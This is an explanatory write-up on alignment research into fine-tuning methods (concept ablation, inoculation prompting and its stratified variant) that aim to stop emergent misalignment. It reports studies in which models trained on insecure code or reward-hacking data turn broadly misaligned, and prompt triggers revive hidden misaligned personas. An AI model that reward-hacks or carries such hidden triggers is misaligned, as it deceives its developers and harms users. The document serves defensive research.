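Suppose there are only two activations and $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ represents malice. One text produces $h=(5,0)$ and another produces $h=(8,4)$. Their components along $v$ are $5\times0.6+0\times0.8=3$ and $8\times0.6+4\times0.8=8$, so the projection gives

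$$(5,0)-3\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(3.2,\,-2.4)\quad\text{and}\quad(8,4)-8\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(3.2,\,-2.4).$$

The two texts differed only in malice, so the later layers now receive the same input for both. Increasing the malice component of $h$ at this layer would not change the loss, so gradient descent does not push $h$ in that direction. For several directions, the formula becomes $h'=h-QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concepts.

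P-ClArC corrects image classifiers with almost the same projection as CAFT, but keeps it in place when the model is in use, while CAFT applies it only during training.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that CAFT reduced misaligned responses tenfold in models trained on insecure code, without changing the training data. The models still learned to write insecure code. The unwanted directions included some that responded to text about violence, illegal activities or secrets. Training on fewer insecure examples also reduces misalignment, but CAFT left much less misalignment in models equally likely to write insecure code.

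An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), tested CAFT on shortcuts that predicted every training label. In one task, models were trained to complete sentences with a pronoun, and the grammatically correct pronoun always matched the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned. Removing the features related to gender eliminated the shortcut. A second task presented two multiple-choice questions at once, and the model had to learn which to answer. CAFT succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of this task. It tends to fail when the two kinds of question depend on similar concepts, such as different points of grammar, because it is hard to find a direction that belongs to only one of them.

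CAFT only blocks one way of fitting the data, and the model may learn another. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a related method that limits how much training strengthens a small set of features linked to misalignment. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but it returned when training continued long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments, each using data that contained both a wanted and an unwanted trait. On average, CAFT did worse than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. Riché and colleagues found the directions differently from the original method and used a language model to judge them, so CAFT might do better if people chose the directions for each task.

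### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers add a prompt to the training examples that requests the unwanted trait, then leave it out when the model is in use. This does not require access to the model's activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the example of mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them also answers other questions in capitalised Spanish. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

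The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This could happen through the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct token's score has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.001 without the prompt and 0.98 with it. The gradient then has magnitude 0.999 without the prompt and 0.02 with it. The capital letters are unlikely with or without the prompt, so the model still learns them. The effect is similar to gradient starvation.

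Several results support this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts tended to work better the more strongly they brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. A developer can therefore compare prompts without fine-tuning a model for each one, although the relationship is noisy. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt much like an effective one, but with no mention of errors in the code, did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a model to associate the name Alice with capitals and Bob with Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after this training.

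Wichers and colleagues applied the method to mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always correct, so the data could teach a model either to solve the problems or to agree with the user. Training prompts that asked the model to agree with the user made it less likely to learn this unwanted behaviour, without substantially reducing what it learned about mathematics.

Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code and examples of reward hacking, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. It also worked for a harmless dataset that causes emergent misalignment, made up of unusual tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Dubiński and colleagues mention that Anthropic has adopted inoculation prompting in training Claude, after it reduced emergent misalignment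 from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production RL.

### The conditionalisation objection

A model can seem to have avoided a trait when it has learned to show that trait only in certain conditions. If every training example contains the same prompt, everything the model learns may come to depend on that prompt. Testing without the prompt then makes the unwanted trait look weaker than it is. Riché and colleagues describe this objection, known as conditionalisation, and note that wanted traits can come to depend on the prompt in the same way.

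Conditionalisation probably explains part of the effect, and how much depends on the experiment. Prompts unrelated to the unwanted trait reduce it in some experiments, but relevant prompts usually work better, which conditionalisation alone would not explain. Varying the wording between examples makes the model less dependent on any one prompt. This often restores the wanted trait, but it tends to bring back the unwanted one too.

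Dubiński and colleagues showed that the inoculation prompt and some other prompts can bring the trait back. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions that asked for a distinctive answer format and had answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of cases when asked its name in that format. With the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the trained models almost never did so in later tests without a system prompt. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back in some models, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning.

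Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that did not cause misalignment in the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why such triggers are hard to guess. How strongly a prompt revived a trait depended less on its wording than on how close the model's internal state was to its state under the training prompt. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models.

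In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained a new word, represented by a specially learned token. But similar cues in later prompts still made the model more misaligned, and negating the inoculation prompt often did too.

The training method also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, 21.6% of the model's responses to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. RL normally trains a model on its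 own responses, often with reasoning, so these results may partly explain Anthropic's success, though they do not show that its models are free of prompts that trigger misalignment.

### Stratified inoculation prompting

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that if every example contains the inoculation prompt, as in the usual method, the data doesn't show that the wanted trait should continue without the prompt or that the unwanted trait should stop. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, includes a small number of clean examples, which omit the prompt and show only the wanted trait.

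Most of their training examples showed both traits, and these mixed examples kept the inoculation prompt. In most experiments, the researchers repeated about 250 clean examples to fill 1,250 of the 5,000 places in the training set. The prompts for these clean examples varied, but none asked for the unwanted trait. Some were ordinary instructions to be helpful, and others were unrelated statements, such as one about how long honey keeps. The rest asked for the opposite of the unwanted trait or told the model not to follow the inoculation prompt.

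The table compares this with standard inoculation on the same 250 or so clean examples, used once each. Scores run from 0 to 100. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait under prompts that do not request it.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted trait, standard | Wanted trait, stratified | Leakage, standard | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all examples clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
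| Introducing itself / flattery | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French / capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stating its confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Advice for different cases / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

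Leakage fell in all six experiments, and the wanted trait scored higher in five. Emergent misalignment also fell. For the models trained on medical advice, 59.9% of coherent answers to general questions were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.3% after standard inoculation and 10.6% after stratified inoculation. Repeating the clean examples improved standard inoculation too, but stratified inoculation still did better with the same repetition, so the choice of prompts also contributed.

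A simpler alternative is to discard the mixed examples and train only on the clean ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this, repeating the clean examples about 20 times to keep the amount of training the same. Leakage was lower than with stratified inoculation, but the models kept 91% of the wanted trait, compared with 97% under stratified inoculation. In the financial advice experiment, nearly half of the responses were also too garbled to score. The mixed examples therefore mainly protect the model from overtraining on a few clean ones, and add a little to the wanted trait.

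The inoculation prompt itself still triggers the unwanted trait. In the French experiment, the model scored 90.6 for capitals when given that prompt. Adding clean examples may even strengthen this kind of trigger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on reward-hacking examples with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 7% of its responses were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed reward hacking, the rate rose to 16%. In the original data, the prompt always accompanied the task, so the model could associate the bad behaviour with the task. The clean examples showed the task without the bad behaviour, so the prompt became the best predictor of that behaviour.

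Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose to weaken the trigger by pairing the inoculation prompt with some clean responses too. When they replaced up to half of the mixed responses with these clean ones, the unwanted trait under the prompt fell roughly in proportion. They also trained models to show the trait only when the prompt contained a password, which a company could delete from users' messages. Other passwords had much less effect, but the researchers did not search systematically for prompts that get around the restriction.

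### What people need to know

The methods require developers to know different things about the unwanted behaviour. Riché and colleagues developed the inoculation adapters listed in the table. Each is a small set of extra parameters that developers first train to produce the unwanted trait. They then attach the adapter, without changing it, while the model learns the task, and remove it afterwards.

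| Method | What people have to know or supply |
|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Which directions in the activations represent unwanted concepts |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait that makes the model show it |
| Stratified inoculation | The same description, and a few examples that are certainly free of the trait |
| Inoculation adapters | Separate examples that show only the unwanted trait |

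CAFT requires the least foresight. Developers don't have to predict how the model will misbehave or give examples of good behaviour in new situations, because they may be able to spot the unwanted concept by reading the texts that activate it. But this takes a lot of work, and it depends on finding directions that people can interpret. CAFT also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell fine-tuning don't usually give their customers.

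Inoculation prompting needs only a one-sentence prompt, but someone must first suspect the unwanted trait. The suspicion can be quite general, since the same prompt about malice worked for insecure code and for unusual tastes. The model must also be able to follow the prompt. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods for suppressing hate speech, which the model refused to write, and a cipher it had not yet learned. Inoculation adapters suppressed both and left far fewer unexpected triggers than the prompts did, although the basic version of the adapters kept less of the wanted trait.

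Stratified inoculation also requires people to identify clean examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that treating mixed examples as clean increased leakage substantially, while giving clean examples the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it.

Testing the result also requires knowing what was in the training data. A tester who doesn't know that a model was trained on insecure code is unlikely to think of putting coding cues in the test prompts, such as asking for answers as Python strings.
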